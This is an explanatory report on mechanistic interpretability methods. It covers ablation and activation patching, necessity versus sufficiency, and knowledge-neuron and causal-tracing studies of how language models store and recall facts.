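# Inferring what a model's parts do by changing them: necessity, sufficiency and importance

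## How changing a unit tests what it does

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, so no programmer decided what each one is for. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to find out, as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Sometimes researchers only record what happens inside the network while it runs. At other times they intervene by changing a part, running the network again and comparing the outputs. A changed output is good evidence that the part matters, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour needs the part or that the part would be enough without the rest. It is weaker evidence still that the part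 holds the information the behaviour depends on.

The reasoning comes from the study of damaged brains. In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a patient nicknamed "Tan", after the only sound he could make, and found a lesion in the left inferior frontal gyrus. According to *History, citoarchitecture and neurophysiology of human and non human primates’ parietal lobe*, he used this and other observations to place the control of speech there. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* discusses Grobstein's view that lesions can prove a circuit adequate for a behaviour but not necessary, because damage in one place disturbs healthy tissue elsewhere. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, applied the reasoning behind lesion studies to artificial networks. They scored each unit by the network's error without it minus the error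 with it, and removed the units that scored lowest. To their surprise, a network could often lose a unit and still perform to standard without further training. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date the method's wide use on language models to 2020, when Vig and colleagues published causal scores for individual neurons and attention heads.

### The parts of a language model

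A language model given the text "The capital of France is" returns a score for every possible next word. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each. Each token position then has a running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's original vector and whatever each layer so far has added. Every layer block has two stages, an attention layer and then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Each stage computes something from the current stream and adds the result to it.

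Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the last word, "is", can copy information from the stream at "France". Without such a transfer, the last position would have no information about which country the sentence is about. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own term to the sum, so an experimenter can remove one head's term and leave the others in place.

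The MLP works on each position separately, and it consists of neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, split a neuron into a read vector k (their "key"), an activation a and a write vector v (their "value"). With x for the residual stream at that position, and leaving out constant terms,

a = f(x · k), and the MLP's output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

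The function f typically turns negative numbers into zero, so the neuron fires when the stream lines up with its read vector. It then adds its write vector to the stream in proportion to how strongly it fires. Many recent models compute the activation with an additional gate, but the sum keeps this form. *Weight Patching* (2026), for example, treats both heads and gated neurons as units that each add one term to the stream. The read and write vectors are weights, which are the same for every text, while activations differ each time. Changing a weight therefore alters every run of the model, whereas overwriting an activation alters one position in one run.

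At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The same matrix can also be applied to the stream at an intermediate layer. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) did this in *KnowledgeDebugger*, using the older model GPT2-XL and the text "Elon Musk was born in". A token suggesting South Africa first reached the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42.

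If "Paris" has a logit of 14 and the next-highest token, "Lyon", has 10, the margin is 4, and the model answers "Paris" as long as the margin stays above zero. Because the stream is a sum, a neuron's direct contribution to the margin is, apart from a rescaling step, its activation times the amount by which its write vector favours "Paris" over "Lyon". If the activation is 2 and that amount is 1.5, the neuron adds 3 to the margin. The neuron may also affect the margin indirectly, by changing what later layers compute, and its write vector alone doesn't show those effects.

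### Why it is not enough to see a neuron fire

A neuron may fire on every question about capitals and on nothing else without the model using it to answer them. Many neurons fire at once. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, a typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, and in at least roughly 68% of cases the top token in a layer's output was not the top token of any single neuron in that layer. The neuron's output could also favour "Paris" and "Lyon" equally, or a later layer could cancel it.

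A strong connection is no more reliable a sign that a unit matters than high activity is. Mozer and Smolensky trained a tiny network with four inputs, only the first of which was needed to get every answer right. The second input agreed with the right answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.6), and training gave it a connection of 1.23, against 3.15 for the first. Yet removing the second input barely changed the error. They also pointed out that a strongly connected unit whose activity hardly varies does only what a constant could do, which matters for language models too.

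How strongly a neuron fires can differ from how much the model uses it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), an audit of language-selective neurons, encountered this difference when comparing two ways of choosing which neurons to silence. Choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the model's error allowed Chinese to be reliably localised, but not English. Choosing them by how strongly they fire reversed the pattern: English could be localised in seven of nine models, while Chinese could not be localised in two.

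In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty using causal theorist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which places questions about association below questions about intervention. The word "France" in the prompt is a cause of both the neuron's firing and the answer "Paris", so the two would occur together even if the neuron had no influence on the answer.

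### Setting the value by hand

Pearl's notation keeps the two questions apart. Write a for the neuron's activation. The expression p(Paris | a = 0) is the probability of "Paris" among texts on which the neuron happens to be silent. It will be low, since most of those texts have nothing to do with France. The expression p(Paris | do(a = 0)) is the probability of "Paris" when someone forces the neuron to be silent and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. Only the latter concerns the neuron's influence. Mueller and colleagues use it to define the effect of a unit z on a text x:

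effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂)).

Here m is some measure of the output, z₁ is the unit's value in an ordinary run, and z₂ is the value the experimenter replaces it with. Mozer and Smolensky's score is a special case with the sign reversed, where m is the error and z₂ is zero. An experimenter can run a network twice on the same text, changing only the unit, which researchers who study brain lesions have never been able to do.

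The choice of z₂ decides what the experiment tests. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, set out the usual options for ablation, an intervention meant to remove what a unit contributes:

- Zero ablation puts 0 in place of the activation. It tests whether the output depends on the unit's supplying anything at all.
- Mean ablation puts in the unit's average over many texts. It tests whether the output depends on how the unit's value on this text departs from its usual one.
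- Resample ablation (Cirillo and colleagues call it interchange ablation) puts in the value from a different text. It tests whether it matters that the value came from this text.

In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a unit's values with those from another text, chosen to differ from the first in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Values copied from the same sentence in Italian reveal which units handle the language of the text, and values from "The Louvre is in" reveal which units handle the landmark. A pair in which one text calls for the city and the other for the country reveals which units determine the fact to recall about the landmark. Patching does not reveal units whose values are the same for both texts, however much the answer depends on them.

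In scaling, the experimenter multiplies an activation instead of replacing it, to learn whether more of it yields more of the behaviour. The tool of Benz and colleagues has a cruder version, a switch that sets a neuron either to zero or to the highest activation in its layer. Turning a neuron up can show that it is able to affect the output, but not whether its ordinary activation does so.

These distinctions can reverse a finding. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capitals with two options each, such as Paris and Stockholm, and picked out twelve neurons with strong effects. Setting all twelve to zero cut the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, that is a success. But when Yavuz gave the same neurons their values from other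 capital questions, or their average over those questions, the margin did not change. The neurons' activations were almost the same on every question. A typical one had a size of 2.53 and differed from its average by 0.12. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant value that the later layers relied on, much as Mozer and Smolensky had warned, and nothing in the results suggests that they carried information about the country in the question. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation for similar reasons. Zero has no special meaning for most units, and setting a unit to zero can put the network in a state that no text would produce.

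### Breaking a working run and repairing a broken one

Researchers can patch in two directions, called noising and denoising (or restoring). In noising, they start from a run that correctly completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and copy in a unit's value from a run on a corrupted text, such as "The capital of Italy is". If "Paris" disappears, the unit's normal value was, in Heimersheim and Nanda's phrase, necessary to maintain the behaviour. In denoising, they copy a value from the normal run into the corrupted one. If "Paris" comes back, that value was sufficient to restore the behaviour.

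The two directions often identify different units. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize", and nothing else contributes. The corrupted text consists of random words. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so corruption identifies every part. Restoration identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone has no effect because the word "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough because its value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact, and so already reflects their effects. A successful restoration is therefore weak evidence of where the model did the computation.

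For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using pairs of texts that differ narrowly and patching large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, before heads and neurons. To learn whether one unit acts directly on another, the experimenter can let the changed value reach only that second unit, which is called path patching. To confirm a finished account, the experimenter instead corrupts everything outside the proposed set of units, over a wide range of texts, and checks that the behaviour remains.

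### Necessity, sufficiency and importance

The textbook *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Its test for sufficiency, however, restores the component's value in a corrupted run, where many other components are also active. For example, the corrupted run on "The capital of Italy is" still processes English and still registers that the sentence calls for a capital. The experiment can therefore show only that the component's value was enough given this other processing.

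Both words need a stated setting, then. A unit is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails once someone changes the unit, given a list of which other units the experimenter held fixed and which were free to respond. A unit is *sufficient* if supplying its value produces the behaviour in a stated setting where the behaviour was absent. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) takes the same line and adds the reason why it matters: where a network has redundant pathways, a feature that it really does use can look dispensable under ablation. *Importance* is the size of the change in a chosen measure, the effect in the formula above. It comes in degrees, and a unit can be important without being necessary. (Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed more exact definitions of cause, which refine all three notions.)

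In neurology, "necessary" and "sufficient" sometimes describe the damage instead of the damaged part. For example, *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* describes a lesion of structure X as "sufficient" to impair process Y. In this report's terms, that is evidence that X is necessary for Y.

An experiment by Cirillo and colleagues shows that sufficiency implies little about necessity. They used an image-recognition model that had learned to classify sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran it on a recording of rain, but replaced the first MLP's output with its output from a run on a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the model's answer changed. Copying only the second MLP's output, or only the third's, also changed the answer. Each of the three was therefore sufficient in that setting, but these results don't establish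 that a normal vacuum-cleaner run needs any one of them.

### Two neurons

In a toy model, two neurons, A and B, each have activation 1 when they fire and 0 when they do not, and D is the margin for "Paris". We can compare four possible arrangements.

In the additive arrangement, D = 3A + 2B − 1, so each neuron adds its own amount to D. In the parallel backup, D = 4 max(A, B) − 1. Both neurons fire, but either is enough to produce the answer. The standby backup has the same formula, but B is in a later layer and, on questions about France, fires only when A does not. In the conjunction, D = 4AB − 1, so the answer requires both neurons. On the corrupted text about Italy, neither neuron fires and D is −1 in every arrangement. Removing a neuron means setting it to 0 in the normal run, and restoring it means copying its value from the normal run into the corrupted one.

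| Arrangement | Normal run | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Restore A only | Restore B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Parallel backup | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Standby backup | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| Conjunction | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the additive arrangement, removing one neuron at a time gives the right sizes, 3 and 2, which add up to the loss of 5 from removing both. Neither neuron is necessary for the answer "Paris", though, because the margin stays positive when only one of them is removed.

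When one neuron can back up another, removing either A or B alone doesn't change the answer. An experimenter who stopped there would dismiss both neurons, although together they supply the whole answer. Restoration reveals both neurons in the parallel case, where restoring either one brings "Paris" back. It misses B in the standby case because B is inactive in the normal run, so copying its value into the corrupted run changes nothing. An experimenter can discover B's role only by removing B after removing A.

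The two backups give identical results for every removal in the table. What separates them is B's activity once A is gone: in the standby case it jumps from 0 to 1. If the experimenter removes A and holds B at its normal value, the margin falls to −1 in the standby case and stays at 3 in the parallel one. So A is necessary in the standby arrangement with B held fixed, and unnecessary with B free to respond, which is why the definition has to mention what else was free. (In real models such self-repair usually makes good only part of the loss.)

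In the conjunction, by contrast, removing one neuron at a time overstates the neurons' combined effect. Removing either one loses the full 4 points, so the separate losses sum to 8 when there were only 4 to lose, and they can't be read as shares of the credit. Restoring either neuron alone recovers nothing, so a search that restores one neuron at a time would miss both.

Subtracting the two single losses from the loss caused by removing both neurons shows which kind of arrangement is present. The result is 0 for the additive arrangement, 4 for either backup and −4 for the conjunction. Yavuz calculated this quantity for every pair among the twelve capital neurons and also measured all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. No pair departed noticeably from zero, and adding the single losses predicted the effects of the subsets almost perfectly. So additive groups exist, at least among neurons selected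 largely for their strong individual effects. The number of tests needed to check for the other arrangements grows quickly. A single layer of 4,096 neurons has over eight million pairs, and a search through pairs would miss a backup with three members.

### The choice of measure

So far, the measure has been the margin. Patching studies assume that their measure reflects the property of interest, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists this among the assumptions they tend to leave unstated. Three common measures are the margin, the probability of the right answer, and whether the model's top answer changes. These can give conflicting results for the same experiment.

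In the additive arrangement, if "Paris" has only one serious competitor, its probability is 1/(1 + e^−D), where D is the margin. Removing A lowers the margin from 4 to 1 and the probability from 98% to 73%. Removing B lowers them to 2 and 88%. The answer is still "Paris" in both cases. Now suppose the question is reworded so that the model is less sure, and the margin starts at 2.5. Removing A still lowers the margin by 3, but this now brings it to −0.5, so the probability falls by 55 percentage points instead of 25 and the answer changes. A has become necessary even though what it does hasn't changed. Removing B still lowers the margin by 2 and doesn't change the answer, but its effect on the probability has tripled, from 10 percentage points to 30.

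For Yavuz's neurons, the measures disagree in the opposite direction. In a pilot run, none of the 4,096 subsets removed even half of the margin. The group matters a good deal when judged by the margin under zero ablation, but counting changed answers would have given it a score of zero.

The result also depends on which behaviour the researcher measures. Studies of image classifiers had found that neurons responding selectively to one class of picture were no more important than others for overall accuracy, and some took this as a warning against reading much into such neurons. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, because selectivity is a reasonably good predictor of a neuron's importance for accuracy on a particular class. A neuron that served only pictures of one breed of dog would hardly affect an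 average over hundreds of classes. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes the relation between selectivity and accuracy on a particular class as significant but weak, with a correlation of about −0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for one class, but many did not matter for any.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures and trusting the difference in logits most when the measures disagree. It changes smoothly, and it matches the way units add their contributions to the residual stream. A yes-or-no measure, by contrast, can attribute the whole effect to whichever of many contributors pushed the total past the threshold. But the difference in logits has a weakness in restoration experiments. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a high score, so a patch that merely damages the model will lower that score and increase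 the difference without raising the score of "Paris". They therefore recommend looking at each answer's score separately.

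## Silencing neurons for "The capital of Ireland is Dublin"

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to trace individual facts, such as a country's capital, to individual neurons. They used BERT, which fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it instead of predicting the next word. Given "The capital of Ireland is" and a blank, BERT returns a probability for every token that could fill the blank. Their version has 12 layers of 3,072 MLP neurons, or 36,864 in all. Dai and colleagues adopted Geva's view of a neuron as a read vector paired with a write vector, and hypothesised that these pairs store facts. They called the few neurons that express a given fact its *knowledge neurons*.

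### A score for each neuron

The score measures how the probability of the right answer changes as one neuron goes from silent to its normal activation at the position of the blank. Write ā for the normal activation, and P(a) for the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter sets the activation to a. Then

score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα.

P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability rises as the activation rises. As α runs from 0 to 1, the activation runs from 0 to ā, and the integral adds up the gradients along the way, which is why the method is called integrated gradients. In practice, Dai and colleagues added up the gradients at 20 evenly spaced points.

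The small changes add up to the total change, so the score equals P(ā) − P(0), the drop in the probability of the right answer when that one neuron is set to zero. This is the effect defined earlier, with that probability as the measure and zero as the replacement value.

Using the gradient only at the normal activation would be a poor substitute. Suppose a neuron with an activation of 2 raises the margin from 1 to 4, and with it the probability of "Dublin" from 73% to 98%. Its score is 0.25. But at 98% the probability can hardly rise further, so the curve is almost flat, and multiplying the gradient there by the activation gives only about 0.05.

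Since the score equals the effect of zeroing one neuron, it has the same weaknesses as that experiment. It misses parallel backups, and it can be high for a neuron that supplies the same constant on every question. Researchers still use the method. *GKnow* (2026) applied it to factual gender and gender bias, and *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) used it to find neurons tied to a model's knowledge about social bias.

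### From 36,864 neurons to about four

A neuron can score highly on a sentence because of its grammar or vocabulary and have little to do with the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues put each fact in several wordings. They used ParaRel, a collection of sentence templates made by experts, which gave them 27,738 facts from 34 relations (such as "capital" or "place of birth") and nearly nine wordings per relation. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those selected for most of the wordings.

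The threshold for "most" started at 70% of the wordings. For each relation, Dai and colleagues adjusted it in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average, 4.13, reflects this choice of threshold at least as much as it reflects the model, so it isn't evidence that BERT uses only four neurons to recall a fact.

Dai and colleagues ended up with two neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10. To see what activates them, they collected web texts that mention both Ireland and Dublin and blanked out "Dublin". The two neurons had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to the capital and largest city of Ireland. The average was −0.30 on a sentence about enjoying Dublin in "Ireland's famed city", which doesn't mention that Dublin is the capital.

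The pattern held across facts, with knowledge neurons averaging an activation of 0.485 on texts containing both halves of a fact, 0.019 on texts containing only the first half, and −0.018 on random texts. For comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the same filter using each neuron's activation instead of its score. The neurons chosen this way had average activations between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three kinds of text, and they recurred across unrelated facts. By contrast, two facts from different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average. Two facts from the same relation shared 1.23, so some of the four probably serve the relation ("capital of") more than the particular fact.

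The filter rests on the assumption that different wordings of a fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on three later models. For each fact, they took all the neurons that the method found for any wording and calculated what share it found for more than one. They called a fact inconsistent if that share was below a tenth. All three versions of the scoring method they used classed 42% of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in LLaMA3-8B. For most facts in the largest model, then, the method found over nine-tenths of the neurons for only one wording, which leaves few that could be called the neurons of the fact.

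### A lower probability and a changed answer

Dai and colleagues next set all of each fact's knowledge neurons to zero at once, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 31.17%. For neurons chosen by activation, zeroing lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling lowered it by 1.27%. These are averages over all 34 relations, and the effect for Dublin may have been larger or smaller.

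Some fall was expected, because the score had selected these neurons by the effect of zeroing each one. The size of the joint effect is new information, though, and so is the result of doubling, since the score only covers activations up to the normal level. The comparison with highly active neurons also supports the warning that how strongly a neuron fires is a poor guide to its influence. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, got a similar result in Llama-7B using a different score. Zeroing the ten neurons that scored highest cut the right token's probability from 21.5% to 9.2%, whereas zeroing the ten most active ones left it at 22.9%.

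A fall of 29% is relative, so if "Dublin" starts with a probability of 0.60, it ends with about 0.43. Whether BERT still answers "Dublin" depends on the probability of the strongest rival. Suppose that rival is "Cork", and that all the tokens other than "Dublin" share the lost 0.17 in proportion to their starting probabilities. If "Cork" started at 0.20, it rises to 0.29 and the answer is still "Dublin". If it started at 0.35, it rises to 0.50 and the answer changes, so the neurons are necessary for the answer only in this second case.

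The percentage also doesn't show how much the neurons affect the logit of "Dublin". Under the same assumption about the other tokens, the logit has to fall by 0.7 to lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.43, but by about 3 to cut a probability of 0.98 by 29%. An average of percentages doesn't distinguish these cases or show how many answers changed. Dai and colleagues' result establishes that the neurons are important, on average, for the probability of the right answer.

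Chen and colleagues did count answers. They found the neurons for one wording of a question, set the corresponding weights to zero, and checked whether the model still answered correctly:

| Model | Type of fact | Answer lost, same wording | Answer lost, other wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Consistent | 55% | 47% |
| GPT-2 | Inconsistent | 50% | 9% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Consistent | 33% | 34% |
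| LLaMA2-7B | Inconsistent | 36% | 11% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Consistent | 28% | 30% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Inconsistent | 34% | 4% |

When the rest of the network was free to respond to the silencing, the neurons were necessary for answering the original question in roughly a third to a half of cases. For inconsistent facts, they were rarely necessary for answering a rephrased version. A model that can no longer complete "The capital of Ireland is" but can still complete "Ireland's capital is" has retained the fact.

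Zeroing the neurons for all wordings at once did better on the rephrased questions, removing 40% to 60% of the answers to inconsistent facts. But it was no longer precise, as it also changed between 30% and 50% of the answers to unrelated questions. In LLaMA3-8B, it roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

### Writing in a new answer

If the neurons store the fact, it should be possible to change the fact by rewriting them. Dai and colleagues tried this on ten facts from each relation. They first dropped any neuron that a tenth or more of the relation's facts had in common, to limit the damage to those facts. Then they changed the write vector v of each remaining neuron to

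v − t + 8t′,

where t is BERT's vector for the old answer and t′ its vector for a new one of the same type, such as another city. The old answer lost its place at the top in 48.5% of cases, and the new one took over in 34.4%. When they made the same change to an equal number of random neurons, the figures were 4.7% and 0.0%.

The control shows that not every small edit of this kind produces the new answer, but it is a weak test. Most randomly chosen neurons probably barely fire on the question, and a new write vector has little effect in a neuron that barely fires. The highly active neurons from the earlier comparison would have been a harder test. With a large enough multiple of t′, they might also have produced the new answer, even though they contributed negligibly to the old one. The experiment shows that an editor can use knowledge neurons to insert an answer, but it is weaker evidence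 that the old answer came from them.

A second edit gives some evidence that silencing knowledge neurons mainly affects their own relation. For each of four relations, Dai and colleagues took the 20 knowledge neurons that appeared most often across the relation's facts and set their write vectors to zero. For place of birth, perplexity rose by 107% on the relation itself and by 1% on other relations. For place of work, the figures were 141% and 10%. But perplexity for place of birth was already 1,450 before the edit. BERT typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so it had little knowledge of birthplaces to erase.

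### Neurons for singular and plural

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same score and nearly the same filter to the English grammar rule that allows "those horses" but not "that horses". They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in this way to look for the BERT neurons that support the right choice of "this", "that", "these" or "those".

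They found neurons as easily as Dai and colleagues had found neurons for facts. The search identified neuron 2096 in layer 10 for 93% of the word pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every pair with "these" or "those". It identified neither neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number. These neurons were in the same upper layers as the ones for facts, and the search singled them out about as clearly.

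Silencing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. This held even for words that the search had not used, such as "both" and "several". But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is more common before a plural noun but also grammatical before a singular one ("scattered rioting"). This would be expected if the neuron reflected which words tend to occur together, but not if it implemented the grammatical rule.

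Niu and colleagues then checked whether the model's choices changed. Almost all stayed the same, although the probabilities had moved in a clear and consistent pattern. The largest fall was in one set of sentence pairs, where BERT preferred the right form in 100% of pairs before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards. In the other three sets, the fall was between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points.

For facts, they relied on measurements of reliability from *Editing Large Language Models* (2023). Reliability is the share of facts for which an edit makes the model give the new answer. For edits to knowledge neurons, it ranged from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and the set of facts. Dai and colleagues' success rate of 34.4% falls within this range. The low end is not a failed replication of their experiment, because the models tested were T5-XL and GPT-J, which are much larger than BERT.

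Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. They have three reasons. The method finds neurons of the same kind for grammar as for facts, so finding some is no sign that a fact is stored there. What the neurons do follows the company that words keep, which is looser than any rule or fact. And if the change in probability measures how much knowledge the neurons hold, they do not hold much, because "the final decision still lies with the rest of the model." (They add evidence from rank-one edits, another way of rewriting MLP weights, which often fail to carry over when someone states the same fact differently.)

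### What a defender can answer

The first reason is weaker than it looks. Neurons score high when they raise the probability of a chosen word, so grammar neurons will score high when the word depends on grammar. That is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of stored knowledge, but it doesn't show what neurons 2141 and 1122 contribute to "Dublin".

The 5.2% figure also needs care, because it concerns grammar. Chen and colleagues' counts are a better guide for facts, and they show that the answer to the original question disappeared in 28% to 55% of cases. Neither set of figures supports the idea that a model keeps a fact only in a few neurons, but a defender needn't claim that. Four neurons are about one in 9,000 of BERT's total, and the fact might be spread over many more.

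Studies of later models give this some support. When Yu and Ananiadou zeroed 300 units per sentence in Llama-7B (100 MLP neurons and 200 similar units inside attention heads), the probability of the right token fell by 99.6%, compared with 0.14% when they zeroed 300 random units. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B could retrieve most facts through at least one alternative set of layers, which would help explain why a model can still give the right answer after losing a few neurons. But the more neurons and routes a model has for the same fact, the less sense it makes to say that the fact is in these four neurons.

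*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) provides stronger evidence for the defence. It used larger groups of neurons, averaging 22 to 28 per fact, in three models with seven or eight billion weights. Each test question needed two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes a certain car. Silencing the neurons for both facts turned between 64% and 92% of the correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. Silencing the same number of random neurons did so for 4% to 26%.

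The same study tested whether the neurons for "the capital of France is Paris" simply promote the word "Paris". In LLaMA3-8B, their average activation was 2.25 on "The capital of France is", and between 1.40 and 1.80 on six other sentences that also end in "Paris", such as ones about the Louvre or the Eiffel Tower. So the neurons respond to more than the next word, although they were still active on the other sentences.

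This comparison doesn't include another capital. If the neurons were just as active on "The capital of Italy is", they would be neurons for questions about capitals and would hold no information about France, much like Yavuz's twelve. Dai and colleagues only zeroed and doubled the neurons' activations, and neither intervention can distinguish these two possibilities. The small overlap between the neurons found for facts of the same relation does support Dai and colleagues, since neurons that served every capital equally should have turned up for every capital.

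### The same score in GPT-2

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the search in GPT-2 Small, a model about as large as BERT that predicts the next word. He looked only at the 3,072 MLP neurons in the last layer and took the 20 with the highest scores on each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were each in the top 20 on 16 to 19 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or the symbol for gold. A neuron that stored one of these facts should not score near the top for the others.

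Balogh then zeroed each prompt's 20 neurons, which raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, barely moved on two and fell on one. He attributes the increase to many of these neurons pushing the model towards common function words such as "the" and "in". Information about the fact reaches the last layer from attention heads, and less counteracts it when the neurons are zeroed. On this account, the neurons are "routing" infrastructure that adjusts a prediction other parts of the model have already put together.

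The rise is odd because zeroing a single neuron with a positive score lowers the right answer's probability. If zeroing 20 top-scoring neurons together raises it, either the neurons must interact strongly or the selection must have included neurons with large negative scores. In the second case, Balogh's groups differed in kind from those that Dai and colleagues silenced.

Another difference is that Balogh's top 20 always contains 20 neurons, however small their scores, and he did not filter them by wording. GPT-2 can also continue "The capital of France is" with "the" or "a", and on Balogh's prompt about France it ranked "Paris" only fifth. Silencing neurons that favour function words could therefore raise "Paris" along with every other city, without making the model better at distinguishing between them. Neither of the neurons for Dublin is in BERT's last layer, and Balogh leaves open whether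 his account applies to BERT, where unrelated facts had almost no knowledge neurons in common.

His last experiment comes closest to testing whether these neurons store the fact. For five pairs of countries, he copied the activations of the 20 top-scoring neurons from the prompt about one country into the prompt about the other. If those activations carried the capital, the first country's capital should have become more likely. It didn't in any of the five pairs, and its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balogh calls the experiment illustrative because it is small. It also covers a single layer, so the swap wouldn't affect a fact that had already reached the stream from earlier layers. Finding where the fact enters the stream requires copying larger pieces of the network's state, at every layer and every word of the prompt.

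## Restoring activations to find where a fact is recalled, and editing it there

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, copied larger pieces of this kind in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of restoring that corrupts the text by adding random noise to its subject. They used the results to choose where to write new facts into the model, and took the success of those edits as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. Later experiments undermined that inference and showed that tracing results depend heavily on how the experimenter corrupts the text.

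### Three runs of one sentence

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes this text normally while the experimenter saves the residual stream at every layer and position. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"). The noise is three times as large as the normal variation between token vectors, which is usually enough to stop the model from giving the right answer. The third run starts with the same noise, but the experimenter overwrites the stream with its saved value at one layer and position. The model then computes everything that depends on that value as usual. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a grid of results.

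Write P for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, P\* for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(h) for its probability in the corrupted run with the state h restored. Then

total effect = P − P\*, and indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*.

If noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 5%, and restoring one hidden state raises it to 60%, the total effect is 85 percentage points and that state's indirect effect is 55 points.

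Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The right answer had a probability of about 27% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one, and they give the total effect as 18.6 points. As expected, some states at the last word of the text had large indirect effects. The model computes its answer from that position, so restoring the final state there restores the answer completely. They also discovered a second group of influential states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring the stream there at layer 15 raised the right answer's probability by 8.7 points, almost half the total effect.

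To find out whether MLPs or attention layers were responsible, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of each separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect that peaked at 6.6 points around layer 17, while restoring attention outputs had an effect of only 1.6 points. At the last word of the text, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked at about 8 points around layer 32.

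In another experiment, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the last subject token but kept that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. This difference did not appear when they kept the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead. The restored state in a low layer therefore acted through the MLPs in the middle layers.

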